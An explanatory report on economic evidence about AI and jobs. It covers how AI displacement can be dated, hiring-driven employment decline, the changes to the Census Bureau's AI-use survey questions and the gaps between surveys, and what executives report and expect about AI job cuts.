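# Can business surveys, job postings and payroll records tell us when AI displaces workers?

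## What would it mean to date job loss from AI?

Displacement is a fall in the demand for human work because a technology does that work instead. Employers can displace workers by laying them off or by not hiring people they otherwise would have. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and forecasters have tried to work out whether AI is displacing workers, when this began and how fast it is happening. Most draw on four kinds of early evidence: surveys of firms' AI use, job postings, scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, and payroll records.

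In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Neale Mahoney and two colleagues argue that a transformation over three years would be a different policy problem from one over 20, because a fast one could put many people out of work at once. But dating job loss first requires deciding which event to date.

### From capability to job loss

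Suppose a company employs people to answer customers' emails. AI models become good enough to write acceptable replies. Some time later the company buys a product that uses one. At first the staff use it only for drafts. Then managers reorganise the department so the software handles routine messages and people handle complaints. The department now needs fewer people, so when someone leaves, the company does not advertise the post. It hires fewer people over the following year, and the number of employees falls.

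Exposure scores belong at the start of this chain. They estimate what AI could do or help with in an occupation, whether or not any employer has bought it. Surveys of firms record the purchase and, if the questions are detailed enough, some of the reorganisation. Job postings come next, and payroll records cover the last two steps, hiring and employment. If events follow this order, the share of firms using AI should rise first, then postings should fall, then hires, and finally total employment. An exposure score is usually a fixed ranking of occupations, so economists use it to choose which occupations to examine and use the other three sources to date the changes.

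AI may reduce hiring before firms start using it. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that hiring depends on what employers expect AI to do later, as well as on the tools they can buy today. A firm that expects to need fewer junior staff in two years might stop advertising jobs now. It's unclear how often this happens. The same paper cites a randomised experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work machines could take over, but they did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles alongside the AI and more training.

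A firm may also buy AI without displacing any workers. It may never reorganise its work around the AI, or it may reorganise and then find more work for the same people.

### Why doing a task need not remove a job

The standard way to think about this comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which treats production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, includes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. Either people or capital (machines and software) can perform each task. Automation moves some tasks from people to capital. This displacement effect, on its own, reduces the demand for labor.

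Two other effects work against displacement. Firms automate tasks that capital can do more cheaply than workers, so their costs fall and their output grows, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as database design or computer security. This is the reinstatement effect.

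The model behind this is fairly simple. Line up all tasks on a scale from N − 1 to N, with the ones that suit people best at the top. Capital performs every task up to a point I, and people perform the rest. In the simplest version, labor's share of the value produced is N − I. Automation raises I and shrinks that share; new tasks raise N and enlarge it. What employers pay for labor in total is then:

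Wage bill = value added × labor share

Say an industry produces $100 million of value and pays 60% of it to workers, a wage bill of $60 million. Automation cuts the labor share to 54%. If value added rises to $105 million, the wage bill drops to $56.7 million. If it rises to $115 million, the wage bill goes up to $62.1 million, even though people now do a smaller part of the work. (A change in the wage bill can come through pay or through the number of jobs, and the model does not settle the split.)

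The worst technologies for workers may therefore be the mediocre ones, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies". These are just good enough to replace people but save so little money that demand hardly grows. Their example is automated customer service. So although a more capable AI system can take over more tasks than a weaker one, it is not necessarily worse for employment.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States suggest how long displacement can go on without an overall loss. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labor demand by about 0.48% a year, reinstatement added back 0.47%, and the wage bill per person grew by 2.5% a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.7% a year, reinstatement fell to 0.35%, and wage-bill growth slowed to 1.33%. They inferred both effects from changes in each industry's labor share that wages and capital costs could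 not explain, rather than observing tasks directly, so the split between the two is less precise than the decimal places suggest.

How much demand grows when a product gets cheaper often determines whether an industry gains or loses jobs. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes employment as L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is the quantity customers buy at price p and A is output per worker. Suppose a translation industry has 100 translators, who each finish 10 documents a week at $100 a document. An AI tool doubles their output, and competition halves the price.

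- If customers now order 2,800 documents a week instead of 1,000, the industry needs 140 translators.
- If they order only 1,400, it needs 70.

The break-even point is 2,000 documents, where demand grows as much as productivity. Economists call demand above that point elastic (an elasticity greater than one) and demand below it inelastic. Demand for cotton cloth was elastic for a long time. Output per worker in US cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption grew a hundredfold, which implies about three times as many workers. Later, customers had most of the cloth they wanted, and further productivity gains removed jobs.

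Bessen's formula assumes that people still do part of the work on every unit. If AI translates whole documents and nobody checks them, extra orders create no work for translators. Bessen argued in 2019 that complete replacement was rare, but it is unclear whether it will stay rare now that AI systems carry out much longer pieces of work by themselves. Exposure scores do not help here because they leave out demand. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own measures.

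### Three different dates

People who argue about when AI "started taking jobs" often have different events in mind. The earliest is the first detectable effect on any group, however small, which may have come in early 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform for freelancers, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

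A net loss in an occupation is a much stricter standard, since fewer people must do that job in total. A group within an occupation can shrink for years while the occupation grows. In the payroll records behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 3.8% a year since November 2022. Across all ages, employment in the same occupations has grown by 1.1% a year, against 2.0% in the least exposed. Economists still dispute how much of the young workers' decline AI caused. But even if AI caused all of it, these occupations taken together have not yet had a net loss in that sample.

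AI could displace many workers before national unemployment rises. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one, so it depends on what people do after they lose a job or fail to find one. Some move to other occupations, and others stop looking. In November 2026, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The first estimate for October had shown higher unemployment, at 4.1%, despite a gain of 165,000 jobs (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). Neither month's figures isolate the effect of AI.

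### How an occupation shrinks without layoffs

Imagine an occupation with 1,000 workers. Each year 40% of them leave, and employers hire 400 people to replace them, so employment is steady. Then AI takes over some of the work, and employers cut hiring from 400 a year to 320 without laying anyone off.

| Year | Workers at start | Leave | Hires | Workers at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 320 | 920 |
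| 2 | 920 | 368 | 320 | 872 |
| 3 | 872 | 349 | 320 | 843 |
| 4 | 843 | 337 | 320 | 826 |

Hiring drops by its full 20% in the first year, but employment falls by only 8% in that year and takes three years to fall by 16%. It keeps falling by smaller steps until it settles at 800, where the 40% of workers who leave each year come to 320, which matches the number hired. Because fewer people leave as employment falls, an economist who looked for AI job loss in separations would think the occupation was getting more stable. The people who lose out are the 80 a year whom employers would otherwise have hired, most of whom will never know it.

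A turnover rate of 40% is realistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 5.3 million separations in the United States in June 2026, roughly 3.3% of all jobs, which is equivalent to about 40% over a year. Of these, 3.2 million were quits and 1.8 million were layoffs and discharges. Many people who quit take a similar job at another firm, though, so an occupation loses people more slowly than its employers do. If 20% left each year and hires fell from 200 to 160, employment would still settle at 800, but after three years it would have fallen only to 902.

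Some evidence suggests that the adjustment works this way in practice. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, studied records from the payroll company ADP and found that the decline among young workers in exposed occupations came mainly from reduced hiring and little from increased separations. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a similar result from Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who compared firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Reduced hiring would also explain why young people are affected first, because they are looking for a first job and a hiring cut reaches them before it reaches anyone already employed.

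### Indices, comparison groups and November 2022

Most charts in this field show employment as an index, which lets economists plot large and small occupations on the same chart. They set a group's employment in some starting month to 100 and express every later month relative to that. An index of 89 means employment is 11% below its starting level.

An index alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy, so researchers add a comparison group, usually workers of the same age in occupations less exposed to AI. In the ADP data, the more exposed occupations had about 11% fewer workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 than in November 2022, and the less exposed occupations had about 10% more. The two indices are therefore 89 and 110, and their ratio is 0.81. This is the source of the widely reported 19%, which means that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below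 where it would be had it kept pace with the comparison group. It does not mean that 19% of young workers' jobs in exposed occupations have disappeared, because roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group.

The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists several reasons they might not have, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Workers can also move between the groups. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and becomes a home health aide lowers one index and raises the other, so the gap counts that person twice.

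November 2022 is the usual starting month because ChatGPT's release is the most visible event in the recent history of AI. Frank and colleagues regard the release as a jump in public awareness and consumer use, but not in what AI could do. Capability was already improving before the release and has improved faster since, so the month does not cleanly separate a period without AI from a period with it. They cite the length of task that leading models complete half the time, which has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and about every three months since 2024.

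The baseline also affects how a chart looks. Every line passes through 100 in November 2022, so two groups that had been growing at different rates for years will appear to diverge there. The months before the baseline can show whether there was a pre-trend, a gap that was already opening. Frank and colleagues found one in unemployment insurance records, where the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. A break right at the baseline would be odd anyway because, as SIEPR notes, AI models could do very little in 2022. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added their broadest set of controls for other causes, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates their results monthly, attributes the earlier declines mostly to factors other than AI.

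## How many firms use AI, and why do surveys disagree?

About a quarter of US firms with employees were using AI in the autumn of 2026, according to the Census Bureau. Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones, so the firms using it employ more than a third of the workforce. Other surveys give much higher figures. At the end of 2025, the three best-known US estimates were 18%, 41% and 78%. They differ partly because 18% is the share of firms using AI, 41% is the share of workers using it, and 78% is the share of workers whose employer uses it at all.

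The share of firms using AI matters for dating job loss because only those firms can have replaced workers with AI so far. Some employers may have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, even if they don't use it yet.

### How the Census Bureau measures AI use

The main US source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. Every two weeks it invites one panel to fill in an online questionnaire, so each panel's turn comes every 12 weeks. The sample leaves out farms, government, a few other sectors, and self-employed people without staff.

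Answering the survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't respond. The response rate averaged about 16% when Bonney, Breaux and colleagues published the first analysis of the AI questions, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), and had fallen to around 10% by the winter of 2025–26. A Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), puts the average at about 20,000 responses per survey at the end of 2025.

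The Bureau uses weights to compensate for missing answers. If small firms in Ohio respond less often than others, each small Ohio firm that does respond counts for more. The weights account for state, sector and size, but they put all firms with 20 or more employees in one size class. They can't correct for a difference in AI use between firms that respond and otherwise similar firms that don't, and it is unclear whether that bias makes estimates of AI use too high or too low.

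Economists accept these weaknesses because the Bureau publishes BTOS results within weeks. Its larger Annual Business Survey is much slower. The AI questions in the 2023 edition covered 2020 to 2022, and the results came out in the fall of 2024 (Goldschlag 2026, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*).

From September 2023 the Bureau asked about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. It also asked whether the business expected to use AI in the next six months.

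Businesses can answer yes, no or "do not know". When the Bureau tested the questions, some of the people filling in the form worked in finance or accounting and knew little about their company's technology. The tests suggested that such people would correctly choose "do not know", and 10–11% of respondents did so in late 2025. The Bureau keeps them in the calculation:

Use rate = yes ÷ (yes + no + do not know)

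If 18% say yes and 10.5% say they don't know, the published rate is 18%. Excluding the "do not know" answers would raise it to about 20%. The choice makes little difference to the level, but it can distort the trend if the share of those answers changes.

### From 3.7% to 25%

The Bureau has changed the AI question twice, so there are really three series.

| Period covered | What the Bureau asked about | Firms using AI |
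|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | Same | 5.4% |
| September 2025 | Same | 10% |
| November 3–16, 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| April 6–19, 2026 | Same | 19.8% |
| September 21–October 4, 2026 | Same | 24.6% |
| October 5–18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| October 19–November 1, 2026 | Same | 25.0% |

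The first two figures come from Bonney and colleagues and the third from Goldschlag. The later figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Census Bureau releases kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. They agree with the Bureau's own *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, which gives a range of 17% to 20% for the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026.

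The jump from 10% to 17.3% in late 2025 came almost entirely from the new wording. It also includes some real growth, because a government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change. But the rate under the old wording had risen 3.9 points over the previous year, about a third of a point a month. At that pace, real growth accounts for well under one point of the jump.

The Census Bureau kept its original question narrow to record significant uses of AI and leave out incidental ones such as drafting emails. Ramp, a corporate card company that publishes its own AI index, criticized this question. Its *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the phrase "goods and services" is vague to most respondents, and that the question missed finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. According to Allen's figures, the new wording raised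 the reported rate from roughly 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Many manufacturers seem to use AI in the office rather than on the production line.

The broader question is probably better for studying displacement, because AI can do the most in office work. But its figures can't be compared directly with those from the old question. Ramp (2026) describes a Census economist who opposed the change because it meant starting the series again and no longer being able to track adoption from 2023 onwards. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not fix this, because the ratio between the figures from the two wordings varies so much by sector.

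When the survey question's wording has stayed the same, firms have predicted their AI use fairly accurately. Goldschlag found that firms' expectations for the next six months predicted the faster growth that began in early 2025. In November 2025, 17.3% of firms used AI, and their answers implied that about 21% would be using it six months later. By mid-May 2026 the rate was 20.6%.

### The "Super Intelligence" question

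In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Starting October 19, the Census Bureau's questionnaire asked whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The Bureau also replaced the question's examples, which had named technologies such as machine learning, with descriptions of uses, including data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service and pricing.

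The first two results, 24.2% and 25.0%, are close to the 24.6% recorded just before the change. Since each survey goes to a different panel, it is fairer to compare each panel with itself 12 weeks earlier. The first panel to receive the new question rose 2.4 points, from 21.8% to 24.2%, and the second rose 2.6 points, from 22.4% to 25.0%. The six panels surveyed from May to mid-July rose by between 1.5 and 2.4 points. So the new name has not caused an obvious fall in reported use, and certainly nothing on the scale of the 2025 break.

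A smaller effect would be hard to detect, because with about 20,000 responses the margin of error on the national rate is at least half a percentage point. The new name and examples could also have had opposite effects, with the name confusing some respondents and the examples reminding others of AI they had forgotten about.

The new wording may have confused some businesses. After the change, 13.9% answered "do not know", according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). That is about three points more than in late 2025, although nobody has established that the renaming caused the increase. If it did, and the extra businesses would otherwise have said yes as often as everyone else, the new wording lowered the use rate by less than one point. If all of them were AI users, it lowered the rate by about three points.

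### The apparent fall among large firms in 2025

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data that seemed to show large companies giving up on AI. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI fell from a peak of around 14% in July to about 12% by the end of August.

Few large firms answer the survey. Allen's figures imply that about 440 firms of this size responded to a typical survey at the end of 2025, so any one survey has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points. Averaging several surveys reduces this error, so chance may not fully explain the drop. The Bureau also replaced its entire sample on July 14, 2025, just as the rate peaked, and the large firms in the new sample may have used AI a little less than those in the old one.

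The shutdown and the new question then ended the old series within weeks, so we can't know whether the dip would have lasted. Under the broader question, Willison's six-survey averages for these firms rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October. If large firms pulled back in the summer of 2025, they didn't for long.

### Why 18%, 41% and 78%?

The 18% figure is the BTOS use rate for December 2025. The other two are from November. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming modeled the Real-Time Population Survey on the government's main household survey. Their survey asks individuals whether they use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. About 41% of the workforce said they used it at work, up from 31% a year earlier. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asks senior executives about their firms. By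 its estimate, 78% of the labor force worked at a firm that used AI.

A hypothetical town has ten firms and 1,000 workers. Nine of the firms have 10 workers each, and the tenth has 910. Only the tenth firm uses AI, and 400 of its workers use it themselves. The share of firms using AI is 10%, the share of workers using it is 40%, and the share of workers employed at a firm that uses it is 91%. These figures differ even though everyone has answered truthfully and used the same definition of AI.

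The US economy is less extreme, but it leans the same way. The table below applies Willison's October 2026 use rates to Allen's figures for how firms and jobs divide by size. (The rate for the smallest class is a simple average of the four groups within it.)

| Employees | Use rate | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Adds to firm-weighted rate | Adds to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
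| 1–49 | 22.6% | 95.0% | 26.6% | 21.5 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 23.1% | 34.2% |

Each contribution is the use rate multiplied by the share. The firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm equally, is 23%, and nearly all of it comes from small firms. Weighting firms by employment raises the rate to 34%, and two-thirds of that comes from fewer than 1% of firms. If every firm with 250 or more employees adopted AI, the firm-weighted rate would rise by half a percentage point, while the employment-weighted rate would nearly double to 68%. The employment-weighted rate is therefore more useful for estimating how many jobs AI could affect.

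Even 34% is probably too low, because the calculation treats a firm with 300 employees like one with 300,000, and the biggest firms tend to use AI most. Census economists can weight each responding firm by its own size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) did this for the winter of 2025–26 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms had 32% of employment. If the ratio between those two figures was the same in October 2026, the employment-weighted rate would have been about 41%.

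Allen suspects that differences in firm size and sampling account for a considerable share of the gap between BTOS and the executive survey. They account for some of it, but even weighted by employment, the BTOS figure is 32%, which is 46 points below the executive survey's 78%. The surveys' questions matter at least as much. The 78% covers AI of any kind, and the figure drops to 54% for large language models alone, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 32% covers AI that a firm uses in a business function. In a special supplement that winter, the Bureau also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and 23% of firms, with 41% of employment, said yes. Comparing that 41% with the 54% aligns the questions more closely and leaves a gap of 13 points, which differences in who answers could plausibly explain.

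This second figure of 41% matches the one from the household survey, but the two are hard to reconcile because they measure different things. The household survey estimates the share of workers who use AI, while BTOS estimates the share employed at firms where anyone does. These shares could only be equal if practically everyone at those firms used AI, which is very unlikely. The household survey also covers government employees, whom BTOS leaves out, but they are too few to explain the discrepancy. Either workers overstate their use, or many of the people who answer for firms don't know that their colleagues use AI.

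### What respondents miss or exaggerate

Evidence suggests that firms overlook some of their workers' AI use. Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that a fair number of employees used AI at work without their managers' knowledge or approval. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares European workers' answers with those of firms in the same country and sector, and in some cases many workers report using generative AI but few firms do. If workers use AI at 23% of US firms but only 18% of firms report using it in a business function, then at roughly 5% of firms or more, staff use AI that the firm doesn't count as its own.

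Allen doubts that unapproved use is still a major cause of disagreement, because executives now report such high adoption. That may be right for surveys of executives, but different people answer BTOS. Someone answering it from the accounts department of a mid-sized company may not know that the sales team writes proposals with a chatbot.

Firms can also use AI without realising it, because software suppliers build it into accounting packages, search tools and customer databases. A business that uses these products may report that it doesn't use AI. Bonney and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that BTOS probably misses such use, along with use that a firm considers too minor to mention.

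Respondents may also have reasons to misreport their firm's AI use, and those reasons have probably changed. Soon after ChatGPT's release, many companies worried about security, and admitting to AI use could be awkward. Now investors and boards expect executives to have an AI strategy, so it is awkward to admit to not using AI. Allen considers this a possible influence and calls for more research on it. If the pressure has reversed, surveys would overstate the growth in AI use as well as its current level, because some firms that hid their use in 2023 would now be reporting it.

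The most serious limitation for working out when AI displaces workers is that a yes doesn't show how much a firm uses AI or what for. A firm where one person used a chatbot to write a job advertisement counts the same as a firm that has handed its customer service to AI agents. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

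Other measures of intensity are also low. In the household survey, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. These figures are from the turn of 2026 or earlier, and AI agents have improved a lot since, so intensity may well have risen faster than the use rate. BTOS could not detect this, because it counts a firm as a user however much AI the firm uses.

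### What firms pay for

Payment records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. The best-known measure based on them is the Ramp AI Index, the share of Ramp's business customers that pay for AI products. Ramp uses card and bill payments from more than 70,000 US businesses, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a review of data on companies' use of AI. The index was 46.6% in December 2025, when the BTOS rate was about 18%. By September 2026, more than half of the businesses were paying for AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

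Ramp's figure is still about twice the Census Bureau's, even though the Bureau has since broadened the question that Ramp said explained the difference. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from Ramp's customer base. Its customers chose a fairly new financial technology firm to handle their spending, so they are likely to be younger and more comfortable with software than the average business. The Census sample includes businesses such as family restaurants that pay their suppliers by cheque, which Ramp's sample probably leaves out.

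Payment data miss free tools and AI built into other software, and counting these would raise the measured rate. They also miss AI that employees pay for themselves. Like BTOS, the headline index counts a firm with a single subscription the same as one with a million-dollar contract, although the underlying payments could in principle show how much each firm spends.

The Ramp index is a better guide to the direction of AI use than to its level. Ramp's customers are an unusual group, but Ramp has not had to reword a question, so its series is continuous through late 2025, when the Census series broke. The index kept rising during those months, including by 1.6 points in December 2025.

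### Does Europe use more AI than the United States?

Official surveys seem to show that firms in Europe are more likely to use AI than firms in the United States. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 8% in 2023, with Denmark highest at 42%. The US Census Bureau's figure was 10% until November 2025 and 17% afterward. In surveys of workers, however, Americans are more likely than Europeans to use AI in their jobs.

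The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) traces much of this contradiction to differences in the questions. Eurostat's survey lists specific technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. The old American question covered only use in production. Among European firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing or sales.

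The economists at the St. Louis Fed then tried to estimate the US figure on the European measure, which counts firms using AI for any purpose. Across European countries, this share was on average five times the share using AI in production. About 7% of US firms used AI in production in early 2025, so the European ratio implied that 34% used it for some purpose. When the Census Bureau later asked about all business functions, 17% of firms reported using AI.

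Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but this seems to explain little of the shortfall, since removing these firms from the American data makes little difference. The economists think the list of technologies matters more. A respondent who answers no to a general question about AI may remember the company's transcription software when they see "speech recognition" in a list. Reported AI use is also higher in the BTOS supplements, which include more detailed lists of this kind, than in answers to the standard question.

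## Do firms that use AI say they cut jobs, and do they?

Very few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. In the most recent responses to the Census Bureau's survey, about 2% of US firms that use AI said it had reduced their employment, and slightly more said AI had increased it. Executives expect small cuts over the next few years. Most studies of actual headcounts find that employment hasn't fallen at firms that adopt AI compared with firms that don't, although one large study finds a sharp fall in junior jobs. These comparisons can miss jobs that disappear at other firms or before a firm adopts AI.

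### What firms tell the Census Bureau

The Bureau has twice added a supplement to BTOS that asks how AI affected the business's total employment over the previous six months.

| Survey period | Increased | Decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023–February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025–February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reads these as shares of firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes the 2% only as a share of "firms", which could mean all firms, but the results of the earlier round make that very unlikely. About 5.4% of all firms used AI in February 2024, and 2.8% and 2.6% also add up to 5.4%. If these were shares of all firms, practically every firm using AI would have had to report a change in employment.

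Among all firms, reported cuts are much rarer, at about 0.14% in the first round (2.6% of the 5.4% using AI) and 0.36% in the second (2.0% of the 18% using AI). AI users became slightly less likely to report a cut, but the share of all firms that reported a cut more than doubled because many more firms used AI. Some of that increase comes from the Bureau's broader definition of AI use.

About 117,000 businesses responded during the second supplement. If 18% of them used AI, the 2% that reported cuts represents around 400 businesses. That is enough to establish that firms rarely report cuts, but not how many jobs each one cut, because a firm that eliminates 5,000 jobs gives the same answer as a firm that eliminates one. Tabarrok notes that weighting firms by employment gives essentially the same percentages, so large firms are not much more likely to report cuts. But this weighting only shows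 how many people work at firms that cut jobs, so the number of jobs lost could still be large or small.

The question is also hard to answer. Suppose one of a firm's 50 employees leaves and the manager decides that the others can cover the work with a chatbot. Whoever fills in the form may not connect the unfilled post with AI, or may not think of it as a decrease in employment. If displacement comes mostly through reduced hiring, respondents will probably underreport it.

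Answers about tasks changed more. In the second supplement, 10% of AI-using firms said AI performed a task an employee used to do. Among firms that said this, the share reporting that AI had taken over a moderate number of tasks rose from 13% to 22% in two years, and the share reporting a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, which is still only about 0.7% of all AI-using firms.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to report a decrease in employment if they used AI in more business functions or invested more in operations to support it. With these two factors held constant, individual workers' use of AI had no significant link to job cuts. This fits the idea that displacement requires a firm to reorganise its work. According to Tabarrok, 64% of adopters said they had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI.

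These are correlations, and a firm under pressure to save money might cut staff and roll out AI at the same time. But firms that used AI more broadly tended to do better commercially, so financial distress is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### What executives expect

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their own firms. More than 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. That reduction is equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries.

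Productivity here means sales per employee, so the three forecasts are consistent. Executives expect to use about half of the productivity gain to sell more and the other half to employ fewer people.

The researchers also surveyed employees, but only in the United States. These employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that American executives expected a reduction of 1.2%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecasts probably deserve more weight. The employees also expected smaller productivity gains than the executives, 0.92% against 2.25%, as AI News reported. Some employees may think AI will matter less. Others may not know their employer's plans, especially plans to leave posts unfilled. British executives expected about two-thirds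 of the reduction at their firms to come from slower hiring.

The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, asked chief financial officers (CFOs) and other senior finance executives about a shorter period. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 734 responses from around the end of 2025. Half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles at their company, 44% described some replacement, and 6% were unsure. Weighted to represent the US economy, their answers implied that AI would reduce employment by just under 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs (95% confidence interval roughly 260,000 to 740,000). Finance and high-skill services accounted for three-quarters of the reduction.

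Expectations differed by company size. Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller companies expected a slight increase. Executives also expected the mix of jobs to change more than the total number of jobs. They expected the share of employees doing routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, with growth in skilled technical jobs partly offsetting the decline.

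These figures are less precise than they look because executives chose from ranges. The researchers counted any expected decrease of between 1% and 5% as 3%, so an expected cut of 1% of staff added three times as much to the average as it should have. An executive who expected a cut of half a percent probably chose "little to no change", which added nothing.

The two surveys agree fairly well, since a reduction of 1.2% over three years is 0.4% a year. In March 2026, Barrero and colleagues also asked about hiring over the next 12 months. Executives expected AI to lower hiring by 0.8% for workers with college degrees and by 1.1% for those without. If a firm replaces 40% of its workforce each year, a 1% cut in hiring reduces its employment by 0.4% in the first year. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the Atlanta Fed helped run all of these surveys.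 Executives gave their answers before most of 2026's improvements in AI agents.

Barrero and colleagues think such estimates are too pessimistic about total employment. Executives can only speak for firms that already exist, so their forecasts leave out jobs at new ones. They also leave out the extra demand across the economy when AI makes products cheaper and raises incomes. But an executive whose firm will lose customers to a competitor with better AI is unlikely to include those losses in the forecast, which biases the estimates in the other direction.

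### Do firms' expectations come true?

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, tested whether firms can predict their own use of AI by comparing industries' BTOS forecasts with actual use six months later. At first, firms adopted AI more slowly than they had expected. They then adopted it faster than expected for a short period, and more recently their forecasts have been close.

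On average, forecasts of AI use came within two percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which published the work. But fewer than one firm in ten used AI for much of this period, so an error of two points could be a fifth of the true figure or more. Accuracy also varied greatly between industries.

This test covered only forecasts of AI use, and firms that predict their AI use well may still be poor at predicting how many people they will employ. In 2019, the Census Bureau asked firms why they had adopted AI, and some said they wanted to automate tasks that workers performed. In a second test, which is more relevant to jobs, Highfill and Samuels compared these motives with what happened in the same industries over the following years. Some goals seem to have been met, but often there was no clear link between motive and outcome. The data were coarse,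 and the firms were using AI from before ChatGPT, so this is weak evidence about whether today's planned job cuts will happen.

Baslandze and colleagues found that executives' year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices, costs and wages in the CFO Survey were fairly close to what later happened at their firms. They did not report a similar check for headcount.

Even a check on headcount would not show whether AI cut jobs, because a firm can count its employees but can't observe how many it would have had without AI. If a company forecast that AI would cut its workforce by 1% and the workforce then grew by 3%, the forecast could still be right, because the workforce might have grown by 4% without AI. Economists therefore need another firm, or a group of firms, to estimate what would have happened without AI.

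### Finding the firms that have adopted AI

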